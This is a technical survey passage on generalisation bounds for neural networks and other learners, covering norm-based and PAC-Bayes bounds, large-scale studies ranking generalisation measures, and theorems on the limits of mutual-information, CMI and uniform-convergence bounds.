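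Here R̂_γ(h) is the share of training examples with a margin of at most γ, k is the number of units in the widest layer, ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and C is a constant. The bound applies to the network without noise. Its penalty grows with the product of the layers' stretching factors and shrinks as the margin grows.

The bound is vacuous for ordinary networks. No example can have a margin above √2·B·Π‖W_l‖, and each term in the sum is at least 1, so the quantity under the root is at least L³k·ln(Lk)/(2n). With three layers, 600 units in the widest and 60,000 examples, this minimum is about 1.01. The constants in the proof make C at least 43, so the bound exceeds 4,000% even with ideal weights. It is looser still for real networks, because the proof assumes that every layer stretches its input as much as possible.

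Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, attribute the looseness of norm-based bounds to three choices: using the same noise on every weight, estimating the noise matrices' spectral norms crudely, and making little use of the network's architecture. They instead optimise the noise distribution, using a formula that derives the optimal posterior from a sensitivity matrix, which describes how strongly each layer's weights affect the output. Different assumptions about this matrix give bounds for fully connected, residual and convolutional networks, including several earlier bounds as special cases. The new bounds are comparable to or tighter than the earlier ones, but could still be vacuous.

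### Ranking ten thousand networks

Jiang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with every combination of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Three choices for each setting gave 2,187 networks. Repeating the experiment five times and running it on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000. They trained each network until its cross-entropy loss reached 0.01, because differences in training loss would otherwise have helped to predict the generalisation gap.

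They scored more than 40 measures with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of networks that a measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. A τ of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no better than chance and −1 is a complete reversal. A measure can get a good τ by tracking a single setting. One that tracked only depth and otherwise guessed would score 0.362. They therefore also computed Ψ, which compares only networks that differ in one setting and averages the result over the seven settings. The depth measure has a Ψ of only 0.11.

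| Measure (CIFAR-10) | τ, all pairs | Ψ, one setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound, centred at zero | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| PAC-Bayes bound, prior centred at zero | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| 1/σ alone | 0.303 | 0.346 |
| PAC-Bayes bound, prior centred at the initial weights | 0.064 | 0.066 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
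| Spectral-norm margin bound, centred at zero | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| For comparison: true gap plus random error of about 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

A Ψ of 0.360 means the PAC-Bayes bound ordered about 68% of pairs correctly. It did well when the learning rate, weight decay, depth or batch size changed, but slightly worse than chance when dropout or width changed. Jiang and colleagues concluded that sharpness measures were the most promising of those they tested.

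The best measure, however, was a form of worst-case sharpness, not a PAC-Bayes bound. Worst-case sharpness replaces random noise with a search for the change in the weights that raises the loss most, and this version limited the change in proportion to each weight's size. It had a higher Ψ than the true gap with a 2-point random error added, although its τ was much lower. The full bound built from the same quantity had a Ψ of −0.059.

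Centring the prior on the initial weights, which helped Dziugaite and Roy obtain nonvacuous certificates, removed nearly all of the measure's ability to rank networks in these experiments. Networks that had moved further from their initial weights tended to have smaller gaps, the opposite of what the bound implies. Optimising the noise separately for each weight in so many networks would have taken too much computation, so Jiang and colleagues did not test the certificates themselves.

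The spectral-norm bound ranked networks almost backwards when the depth changed, with a score of −0.908. Its product has one factor per layer, so it tends to grow with depth, but the deeper networks in this experiment generalised better. Dropout also reduced the generalisation gap while increasing the norms. Both PAC-Bayes measures are based on noise tolerance, but the measured tolerance was moderately informative, while the calculated worst case was misleading.

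### Looking for the worst case

An average score can hide settings in which a measure always fails. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its weakest predictions. They trained networks with 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, training set size and dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN), using ten random seeds for each. They discarded the 300 of these 10,000 runs that did not fit the training data well enough.

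Dziugaite and colleagues compared combinations that differed in a single setting, such as a depth of two blocks against three. With ten seeds on each side, each comparison has 100 pairs of networks. The sign-error is the share of these pairs in which the measure and the gap change in opposite directions. It corresponds to (1 − Ψ)/2, so the PAC-Bayes bound's Ψ of 0.360 is an average sign-error of 32%. They weighted the pairs by how clearly their gaps differed and dropped pairs whose gaps could not be told apart with a test set of 10,000 images. A measure's robust score is its highest sign-error in any comparison.

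Across 1.6 million evaluations, each of the 24 measures had at least one comparison in which it was wrong for every pair. The results varied by setting:

- **Training set size.** Most measures correctly fell as the training set grew. Some based on the size of the weights rose instead, mainly for shallow, narrow networks.
- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most comparisons. A PAC-Bayes measure with noise scaled to each weight did well when the depth changed from three blocks to four, but failed from four to five. Nearly all its failures were on CIFAR-10.
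- **Width.** The gap barely changed with width, so only 328 of 4,000 comparisons remained after the noise filter. Every measure had a worst-case sign-error close to 100% in these.
- **Learning rate.** Measures based on the size of the weights did better than the others.

This standard is severe, because a measure that fails in one comparison out of thousands gets the same score as one that always fails. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore also reported the 90th percentile of each measure's sign-error across comparisons. On SVHN alone, this percentile was close to zero for many measures. They also found that PAC-Bayes flatness measures were among the best at predicting the size of the generalisation gap, after fitting a scale and an offset.

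In both studies, PAC-Bayes flatness measures did fairly well on average and spectral norms did badly. For changes in depth on CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues found several good measures, but Dziugaite and colleagues found none much better than chance. Most of the networks Jiang and colleagues trained used dropout and none of Dziugaite and colleagues' did, so a measure's score depends partly on which networks the researchers chose to train.

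### Small changes in training

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, call a measure fragile if a small change in training changes it substantially but barely affects the test error. In one experiment, they trained ResNet-50 networks on FashionMNIST and changed only the optimiser or the learning rate. They tracked the path norm, which is computed by squaring every weight, feeding the network an input of ones and summing its outputs. They also tracked the PAC-Bayes bound with a prior centred at zero, using 10,000 images and increasing the share of wrong labels.

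| Optimiser and learning rate | Path norm as the training set grows | PAC-Bayes measure as labels become noisier |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | Starts near 100,000 and falls steadily | Stays at 12 to 13 |
| Adam, 0.01 | Near 0.1, falling and rising | Rises from 3.6 to 4.7 |
| Adam, 0.001 | Starts between 100,000 and 1 million, then falls about ten-thousandfold | Stays near 8, slightly U-shaped |

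Zhang and Louis report that the networks' test error curves stayed similar across the three recipes. The PAC-Bayes measure varied by a factor of about three, far less than the path norm. Every value in the last column is above 1, so each would be vacuous as a penalty on the error rate.

The PAC-Bayes measure also had nearly identical values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors differed greatly. With Adam, it kept growing after the network had reached 100% training accuracy, whereas with SGD it levelled off.

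Zhang and Louis measured fragility by comparing pairs of runs whose test errors differed by at most 1, 2 or 5 percentage points. Their score is the typical ratio between the two values of a measure, on a logarithmic scale, after subtracting the variation due to random seeds. They covered two datasets and three architectures, with learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1, two optimisers and two rules for when to stop training. The PAC-Bayes bound centred at zero was substantially unstable. The number of weights had a score of zero, the most stable possible, but it ranked networks worse than chance in the experiment of Jiang and colleagues, so stability alone does not make a measure useful.

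Zhang and Louis also prove that two training schedules can produce identical predictions at every step while the weights of one grow exponentially, so that measures of weight size grow without limit. This applies to networks whose output does not change when all the weights are multiplied by the same number, as normalisation layers can ensure. Zhang and Louis list standard PAC-Bayes measures among those affected, but ‖w‖/σ should not change, because doubling the weights of such a network doubles the noise it tolerates.

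A PAC-Bayes bound on functions instead of weights avoided these problems. If a network with random weights fits the whole training set with probability p, restricting the prior to the networks that fit gives a posterior with a divergence of ln(1/p) from the prior. The calculation does not use the optimiser or learning rate. This bound was nonvacuous, rose with the share of wrong labels and put the three datasets in the right order. But Zhang and Louis estimate p with a Gaussian process, an approximation to very wide networks, so the bound does not reflect what a particular training run learned. It is stable partly because it omits the effects of training that the other measures are meant to capture.

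They also examined the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues. The KL divergence in these bounds hardly changed with training set size or between MNIST and CIFAR-10, while the compressed network's training error was large and rose towards its test error as the training set grew. The bounds are still valid, but their KL term does not explain why one dataset is harder than another. Later codes, whose bounds tighten as models grow, do vary in length with the data.

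### Association and cause

These experiments show whether a measure and the gap change together across the settings the researchers varied, but something else may cause both to change. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. A bound on its risk based on the length of its weight vector may track the risk well. But doubling all the weights leaves every prediction unchanged, so the length itself does not cause the errors.

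Jiang and colleagues tried to get closer to causes by calculating the conditional mutual information between the direction in which a measure changes and the direction in which the gap changes. They conditioned on up to two training settings at a time, to remove associations that those settings create. On a scale from 0 to 1, the spectral-norm bound centred at the initial weights scored highest, at 0.056, followed by worst-case sharpness relative to weight size, at 0.054. The score ignores direction, so a measure that ranks networks backwards can still score well. Dziugaite and colleagues object that the other five settings can still influence both the measure and the gap. Conditioning on all seven would not help, because nothing would then be left to vary.

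A measure can rank networks correctly by generalisation gap without being a valid certificate. For example, a measure equal to a tenth of the true gap would rank the networks perfectly but underestimate every gap. A PAC-Bayes certificate is valid because of its proof, even if it ranks networks badly.

Göring and colleagues tested directly whether the grouping of classes that their certificate measures helps networks generalise. They trained networks on SVHN with a penalty that destroys this grouping by pushing apart the representations of images from the same class. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, but test accuracy fell towards the 10% expected from guessing.

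## Theorems about what these bounds cannot do

Several theorems show that, for particular learning problems, a loose certificate is not merely the result of a poor prior or an inefficient code. They prove that every successful learner has a large mutual information, KL divergence or CMI on at least one data distribution, so a bound built on that quantity cannot explain the learner's success there. Most of these theorems concern simple problems constructed for the proof, and none shows that a bound must be loose for a network trained on real images.

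### Mutual information

If the inputs are continuous, a threshold learner that returns one of its training inputs as the threshold has infinite mutual information between its output and its sample. In *Learners that Use Little Information*, Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017) asked whether a better choice of learner could avoid this. They considered learners that always return a threshold with no training errors, on inputs from an ordered list of N points. For every such learner, there is a distribution on which the mutual information between the output and the n training examples is at least a constant times (log₂ log₂ N)/n² bits.

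The proof gives the learner samples in which one point i has label 0, a higher point j has label 1, and the other n − 2 examples are copies of the lowest point. The learner's threshold must then lie between i and j. These thresholds form a table with a row for each i and a column for each j. For any learner, some row or column of the table for N points contains at least about ½ log₂ N different thresholds. The proof splits the list of points in half. By the same argument on a smaller table, the low half has a row with many different low thresholds, and the high half has a column with many different high thresholds. The cell where this row and column meet contains either a low threshold, which is new to the column, or a high threshold, which is new to the row. Doubling the number of points therefore adds one more threshold to the row or the column.

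If it is a row, the hard distribution fixes that i and draws j from the columns with different answers. The threshold then identifies j, which takes about log₂ log₂ N bits. The bound is divided by n² because a sample has the required form with a probability of order 1/n². Nachum, Shafer and Yehudayoff (2018), in *A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning*, removed this factor by observing that a learner reveals no more if it first shuffles its examples. They also constructed classes of VC dimension d for which every such learner must reveal at least order d·log log(N/d) bits.

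These limits grow without end as N grows, but extremely slowly. Bassily and colleagues showed that a learner choosing at random among the thresholds that fit its data reveals at most log₂ log₂ N + 1 bits. For 64-bit inputs, this is 7 bits, or 4.9 nats. With 60,000 examples, the mutual information bound on that learner's average gap is 0.6%. The theorems therefore matter for idealised real numbers, and they concern thresholds and similar classes rather than neural networks. They also depend on the learner having no access to the input distribution. With access to it, every class of VC dimension d has an accurate learner that reveals only order d·log n bits.

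### PAC-Bayes

Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, proved a similar result that covers every learner of thresholds, including those that make training errors or return predictors that are not thresholds. Take any learner that turns n examples into a posterior Q, and any number K, however large. There is a distribution, which some threshold classifies perfectly, such that for every prior P, with probability at least 1/16 over the sample,

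KL(Q‖P) > K  or  R(Q) > 1/4

The task is easy, since any learner that fits its data perfectly gets an error below 1/4 in 99% of samples with fewer than 50 examples. A learner that does this well must have a divergence above K in at least 5% of samples, even if the prior depends on the distribution.

The order of the choices is essential, because the distribution depends on the learner. If someone fixed the distribution first, a learner could restrict itself to 100 thresholds spread evenly through it. A uniform prior over these would give a divergence of at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. No single distribution is hard for every learner, so the proof has to construct one for each:

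1. Find a set of inputs on which the learner responds only to the order of its training inputs and not to their values. On this set, the probability that Q labels a new input 1 depends, almost exactly, only on how many training inputs lie below it. Ramsey theory, which finds regular patterns inside any large enough structure, guarantees such a set if the domain is big enough.
2. Draw the inputs uniformly from this set, with the true threshold in the middle.
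3. A learner with an error below 1/4 must give clearly different answers on the two sides. Its probability of answering 1 can change only at training inputs, so at one of them it jumps by at least 1/(8n).
4. Anyone who draws enough predictors from Q can locate this jump by binary search. The input where it occurs could have been any of M points, and a prior that does not depend on the sample cannot favour them all. For at least a quarter of the positions, the divergence is at least of order log M/(n² log log M).

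M can be arbitrarily large, so the divergence has no upper limit. But the Ramsey step needs an enormous domain. From N points, it guarantees a set whose size is the logarithm of N taken n times, divided by (40n)³ⁿ. With two training examples and 64-bit inputs, this is 6 divided by about 260 billion, so the theorem does not limit PAC-Bayes bounds for such inputs. A uniform prior over all 2⁶⁴ thresholds gives any single threshold a divergence of 44 nats, so the binary KL bound for a threshold with no errors on 60,000 training examples is 0.09%. Livni and Moran call the mild dependence on domain size perhaps the biggest caveat of their result.

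The theorem applies to a deep network trained by SGD with noise added to its weights if the network's input is a single number. In that case, it implies that the bound gives no useful guarantee for some distribution on an extremely large domain. This result has no consequences for image data.

According to *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023), the same obstacle arises not only for thresholds but for every class with infinite Littlestone dimension. This dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner when examples arrive one at a time and some classifier in the class fits them all. For thresholds on N points it is about log₂ N, because the adversary can keep asking about the middle of the remaining range.

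Conditioning on a supersample removes the obstacle, because a prior that depends on the 2n candidate examples has only 2n positions to cover. Training the prior on part of the data also avoids the theorem, because the learner can then return the prior as its posterior.

### Why accurate learners carry traces of their data

CMI has a different weakness, which appears in high dimensions and is usually studied in stochastic convex optimisation. The learner picks a vector w of length at most 1 in d dimensions, and the loss is convex and Lipschitz in w. SGD reaches an excess risk of order 1/√n in any dimension, but some other methods with low training loss overfit unless n grows with d, so success depends on the algorithm, as it does with large neural networks.

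Suppose each example z has d coordinates, each equal to 1/√d or −1/√d, so that its length is 1. The loss is ½‖w‖² − ⟨w,z⟩, where ⟨w,z⟩ is the inner product. This loss equals half the squared distance between w and z, minus a constant, so the learner that minimises training loss returns the average of its examples.

Suppose n = 1,000, d = 64,000, and every sign is random, with + and − equally likely. Two different examples are then almost orthogonal. The inner product of the average with one of its training examples is 0.001 from that example itself, plus a random part of about 0.000125 from the other 999. For a fresh example, only the random part remains. The training example's own contribution is eight times the size of this noise, so someone who sees w and the supersample can tell which example was used for training in essentially every pair. The CMI is therefore close to its maximum of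 693 nats. The loss has a range of 2, so the square-root CMI bound is about 2.4, while the true generalisation gap is 0.001.

With 20 dimensions instead of 64,000, the random part would be about 0.007, and the training examples would be hard to pick out.

One might hope that a learner could be equally accurate without leaving these traces. A fingerprinting lemma, which originated in research on privacy attacks, shows that it can't. Consider one coordinate, scaled to ±1, whose unknown mean p is uniform between −1/3 and 1/3. The learner sees n draws zᵢ and returns an estimate p̂. The lemma states that

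E[ c(p)·(p̂ − p)·Σ(zᵢ − p) ] + E[(p̂ − p)²] ≥ 1/27,  with c(p) = (1 − 9p²)/(9 − 9p²)

The first term measures how far the learner's error follows the random fluctuations of its sample, and the second is its mean squared error. A learner that always answers 0 has a first term of zero, but its squared error is 1/27. If the squared error is below 1/54, the first term is above 1/54. A single coordinate carries very little information about any one example, but the signal from d coordinates grows in proportion to d, while the noise grows only like √d.

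Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, used this lemma to show that every learner with an excess risk of ε must reveal at least order d/(ε⁵n⁶) bits on some distribution, apart from logarithmic factors. At the rate ε = 1/√n, this is d/n^{3.5}, which grows without bound as d increases. The constant in the proof is about 3 × 10⁻²⁹, so the theorem describes scaling but gives no useful number for any realistic d. The proof uses a simple example, the squared distance between w and z, for which classical theory guarantees a gap of order 1/√n for every w at once, whatever the dimension. Any assumption that made the mutual information bound useful in high dimensions would have to exclude this example.

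Livni left open whether CMI does better, and pointed out that a learner can keep its CMI low by training on only √n of its examples. With 60,000 examples, that is 245, so the CMI is at most 170 nats, which gives a bound of 7.5 percentage points for a loss between 0 and 1. But the excess risk is then of order 1/√245, or 6%, whereas training on the full sample allows order 1/√60,000, or 0.4%.

Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, proved that mutual information, CMI and PAC-Bayes bounds cannot establish the optimal rate for gradient descent. Adding Gaussian noise to the final weights, a common way to limit the information, does not solve the problem.

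Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) then settled the question for all learners in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*. For the loss −⟨w,z⟩ at the optimal sample size, every learner that is accurate with high probability has a CMI of order n on some distribution. This also rules out small compression schemes, because their CMI is low. In *On Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025) turned these traces of the training data into an attack. Their tracer is given w, one example and the population mean, and it flags a constant fraction of the training examples while rarely flagging a fresh one.

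| Work | What accuracy or the algorithm makes large | Learners covered | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livni | Mutual information, order d/(ε⁵n⁶) | Every accurate learner | Any; the limit grows with d |
| Haghifam and colleagues | CMI bounds, even when one records only losses | Gradient descent | 2n² |
| Attias and colleagues | CMI, order n | Every learner accurate with high probability | At least order n² log n |
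| Voitovych and colleagues | Number of traceable examples, order n | Every learner with an average excess risk of order 1/√n | At least order n |

None of these theorems covers a deep network, because its training loss is not convex in its weights. Training only the last layer on fixed features with the logistic loss is convex, but a ResNet-18 has 512 features in its last hidden layer and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so d is about a hundredth of n, far too small for these theorems.

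### Loss-difference CMI

Yueksel (2026) proved in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* that accuracy makes the loss-difference CMI large as well as the CMI. A lower bound on CMI does not imply this, because the loss differences could in principle reveal nothing even when the weights reveal everything.

The theorem covers linear predictors with a smooth convex loss that has a nonzero slope at zero, such as the logistic loss, with or without a regulariser. This includes logistic regression with ridge regularisation, which penalises the squared length of w. The examples are sign vectors as above, with at least 32 dimensions. The theorem applies to any learner that returns a w of length at most 1 and, at the optimal sample size, has an expected excess risk of at most ε on every distribution in this family. For each such learner, the loss-difference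 CMI, summed over all pairs, is of order n bits on some distribution in the family. The gap of every such learner is nevertheless at most 4L/√n, where L is the greatest slope of the loss. Yueksel checked the proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checkable mathematics.

Accuracy on one distribution would not be enough, because a learner that always returned the best w for a known distribution would be optimal there, yet its output would reveal nothing about its sample.

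For the averaging learner in the example above, the regulariser ½‖w‖² cancels when one subtracts the two losses of a pair. This leaves the inner product of the average with the training example minus its inner product with the ghost example. With 1,000 examples and 64,000 dimensions, this is 0.001 plus noise of about 0.00018, so the sign of the loss difference identifies the training example almost every time, and each pair reveals nearly a full bit.

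The bound fails because it combines this information with the range of the loss. The information measures only how reliably one can infer the coin flip from the loss difference, so a difference of 0.001 with a dependable sign carries as much information as a difference of 1. The proof of the standard bound allows each difference to be as large as the range of the loss, which is 2 here, although the actual differences are about two thousand times smaller. The resulting bound is about 2.4 for a gap of 0.001.

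Yueksel also measured the information for n between 50 and 3,000, with 64 dimensions per example and distributions whose means were close to zero. Every run gave between 0.89 and 0.92 bits per pair, for both the averaging learner and ridge-regularised logistic regression. For the averaging learner, the range-scaled bound was always at least 2.09, and it was 128 times the gap at the smallest n and 6,290 times the gap at the largest. The theorem establishes the scaling, but in the ridge case it guarantees only about 0.0004 bits per pair, far less than was measured.

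Replacing the range by the typical size of the loss differences restores the right order:

gap ≤ (1/n) Σ √( 2·E[dᵢ²]·I(dᵢ;Uᵢ) )

In the example, this gives 0.0012. The information adds nothing here, because the root-mean-square loss difference, 0.00102, is already a smaller upper limit on the gap.

The problem does not affect error rates in the same way. If every loss is 0 or 1, any nonzero difference has size 1, so no tiny difference can reveal a pair's coin flip. The theorem does not cover the experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which used classification error, or Dong and colleagues' conversion of real-valued losses into random 0s and 1s. With this conversion, a loss difference of 0.001 in the ridge example would change the probability of a 1 by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the randomness would hide nearly all the information.

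Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to the observed loss differences similarly reduces the worst-case information to order n/(1 + (τ/ε)²). In the example, ε is 0.0005, so noise with τ = 0.005 reduces the information about a hundredfold.

The theorem also limits privacy, since strongly private learners have low CMI. Yueksel shows that an accurate learner in this class cannot have a privacy parameter close to zero unless its privacy guarantee can fail with probability at least of order ε.

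### Projecting and rounding the output

In *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) argue that these failures are not inherent to CMI. They measure the information in a compressed version of w, then add the difference between the generalisation gaps of w and the compressed version. To compress w, they project it onto a few random directions, chosen without looking at the data, and add noise to the result or round it.

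For the loss −⟨w,z⟩, projecting w onto a single random direction is enough. The stand-in for w is θ times a rounded value of ⟨θ,w⟩, where θ is a random vector with independent standard Gaussian coordinates. Any one stand-in is a poor approximation of w, but the average over θ equals w. Since the generalisation gap is linear in w, the stand-in's average gap equals that of w. One rounded number carries only a few bits of information about the coin flips, however many examples and dimensions there are. Sefidgaran and colleagues obtain a bound of 8/√n for vectors of length at most 1. It covers the examples of Attias and colleagues and of Livni, where the earlier bounds did not shrink with n.

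The repair recovers the 1/√n rate, but for this loss one can get a better bound without information theory. The gap is the inner product of w with the difference between the sample mean and the population mean, so it cannot exceed the length of that difference, which averages at most 1/√n. The repaired bound is eight times larger. The repaired bound also holds for every learner on this problem, so it cannot explain why one generalises better than another. For the averaging learner, the true gap shrinks like 1/n, but the repaired bound shrinks only like 1/√n. At n = 1,000, the gap is 0.001 and the repaired bound is 0.25.

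Sefidgaran and colleagues also conclude that memorisation is not necessary for good generalisation, because no tracer can identify the training examples from their stand-in for the learner's output. This does not contradict Attias and colleagues, whose theorem concerns accurate learners that return a vector of bounded length. The squared length of the stand-in grows like the original dimension divided by the number of directions, so the stand-in far exceeds that bound. A tracer can still identify training examples from the learner's actual output.

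The repaired bound shrinks only like n^{−1/4} for a wider family of problems, in which the loss is a possibly non-convex function of an inner product. Sefidgaran and colleagues leave open how far the method extends to more general learning problems. Yueksel's theorem neither supports nor refutes such an extension, because the projected output is a different quantity from the loss differences.

### Uniform convergence and overparameterised networks

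In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) studied bounds that hold simultaneously for every predictor in a set. They proved that the best such bound can still be vacuous when the set is as small as possible, containing only the predictors that the learner returns on typical samples.

In their example, each input has a signal part that determines the label and many coordinates of Gaussian noise. One step of gradient descent from zero gives a linear classifier that is right on almost every fresh input. On a fresh input, the signal contributes about 4 to the score of the correct label, and the noise contributes almost nothing. On a training input, the noise contributes about 32, because the classifier's weights contain that input's own noise vector. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input gives a sample exactly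 as probable as the original, but the classifier scores about 4 − 32 = −28 on each of its inputs and gets them all wrong. A bound that limits the gap in both directions, for all typical samples and all predictors the learner returns, must therefore allow a gap of nearly 100%.

The argument applies to any bound whose penalty depends only on the predictor, such as its code length, if the penalty also limits how far the empirical risk can exceed the population risk. The binary KL form of PAC-Bayes limits the gap in this direction, so if nearly all networks drawn from Q misclassify the reversed sample, the divergence of Q from the prior must be large. A PAC-Bayes bound can succeed here only if the posterior is random enough to hide the memorised noise vectors. CMI computed from the weights also fails, because the training inputs can be identified from the weights. But CMI computed only from classification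 errors is close to zero, because the classifier makes no errors on its training inputs and almost none on the ghost examples.

The theorem covers a linear classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter also trained a ReLU network with one very wide hidden layer on points from two concentric spheres, and found that it misclassified a similarly altered copy of its training set. This is experimental evidence from synthetic data, so it does not show that uniform convergence must fail for networks trained on images. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (*In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, 2020) reply that uniform convergence can be applied to a simpler surrogate and the difference between the two bounded separately. In the example above, the surrogate could be the classifier without its noise weights.

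In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved that, in the overparameterised setting, no bound that depends only on the training sample and the learned predictor can be close to the true risk for every learner and every distribution.

For example, suppose a class can label 100n points in every possible way, and the inputs are uniform over these points. In the first case, the true labelling is chosen at random, and the learner returns a random labelling that fits its n examples. It has seen at most 1% of the points, so its population risk is about 50%. In the second case, the learner ignores its data and always returns one particular labelling, which happens to be the true one, so its risk is zero. If that labelling was also chosen at random, the sample and predictor have the same joint distribution in both cases. A bound computed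 only from the sample and the predictor therefore cannot distinguish the two cases. To be valid for the first learner, it must usually be at least about 50%, which is far too large for the second.

This theorem covers deep networks, because a network with many more weights than examples can usually fit any labels. But it concerns tightness across all distributions, so a bound may still be tight for networks trained by SGD on CIFAR-10. PAC-Bayes certificates are tight for the predictors that their prior favours and loose for the rest. A held-out bound uses knowledge of which examples the learner never received, and the sample and the predictor do not contain that information.

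Gastpar and colleagues also considered bounds that may depend on the learning algorithm. They found a trade-off between how much an algorithm can learn and how tight a bound for it can be across all distributions. They conclude that tight bounds for overparameterised models require assumptions about the data.
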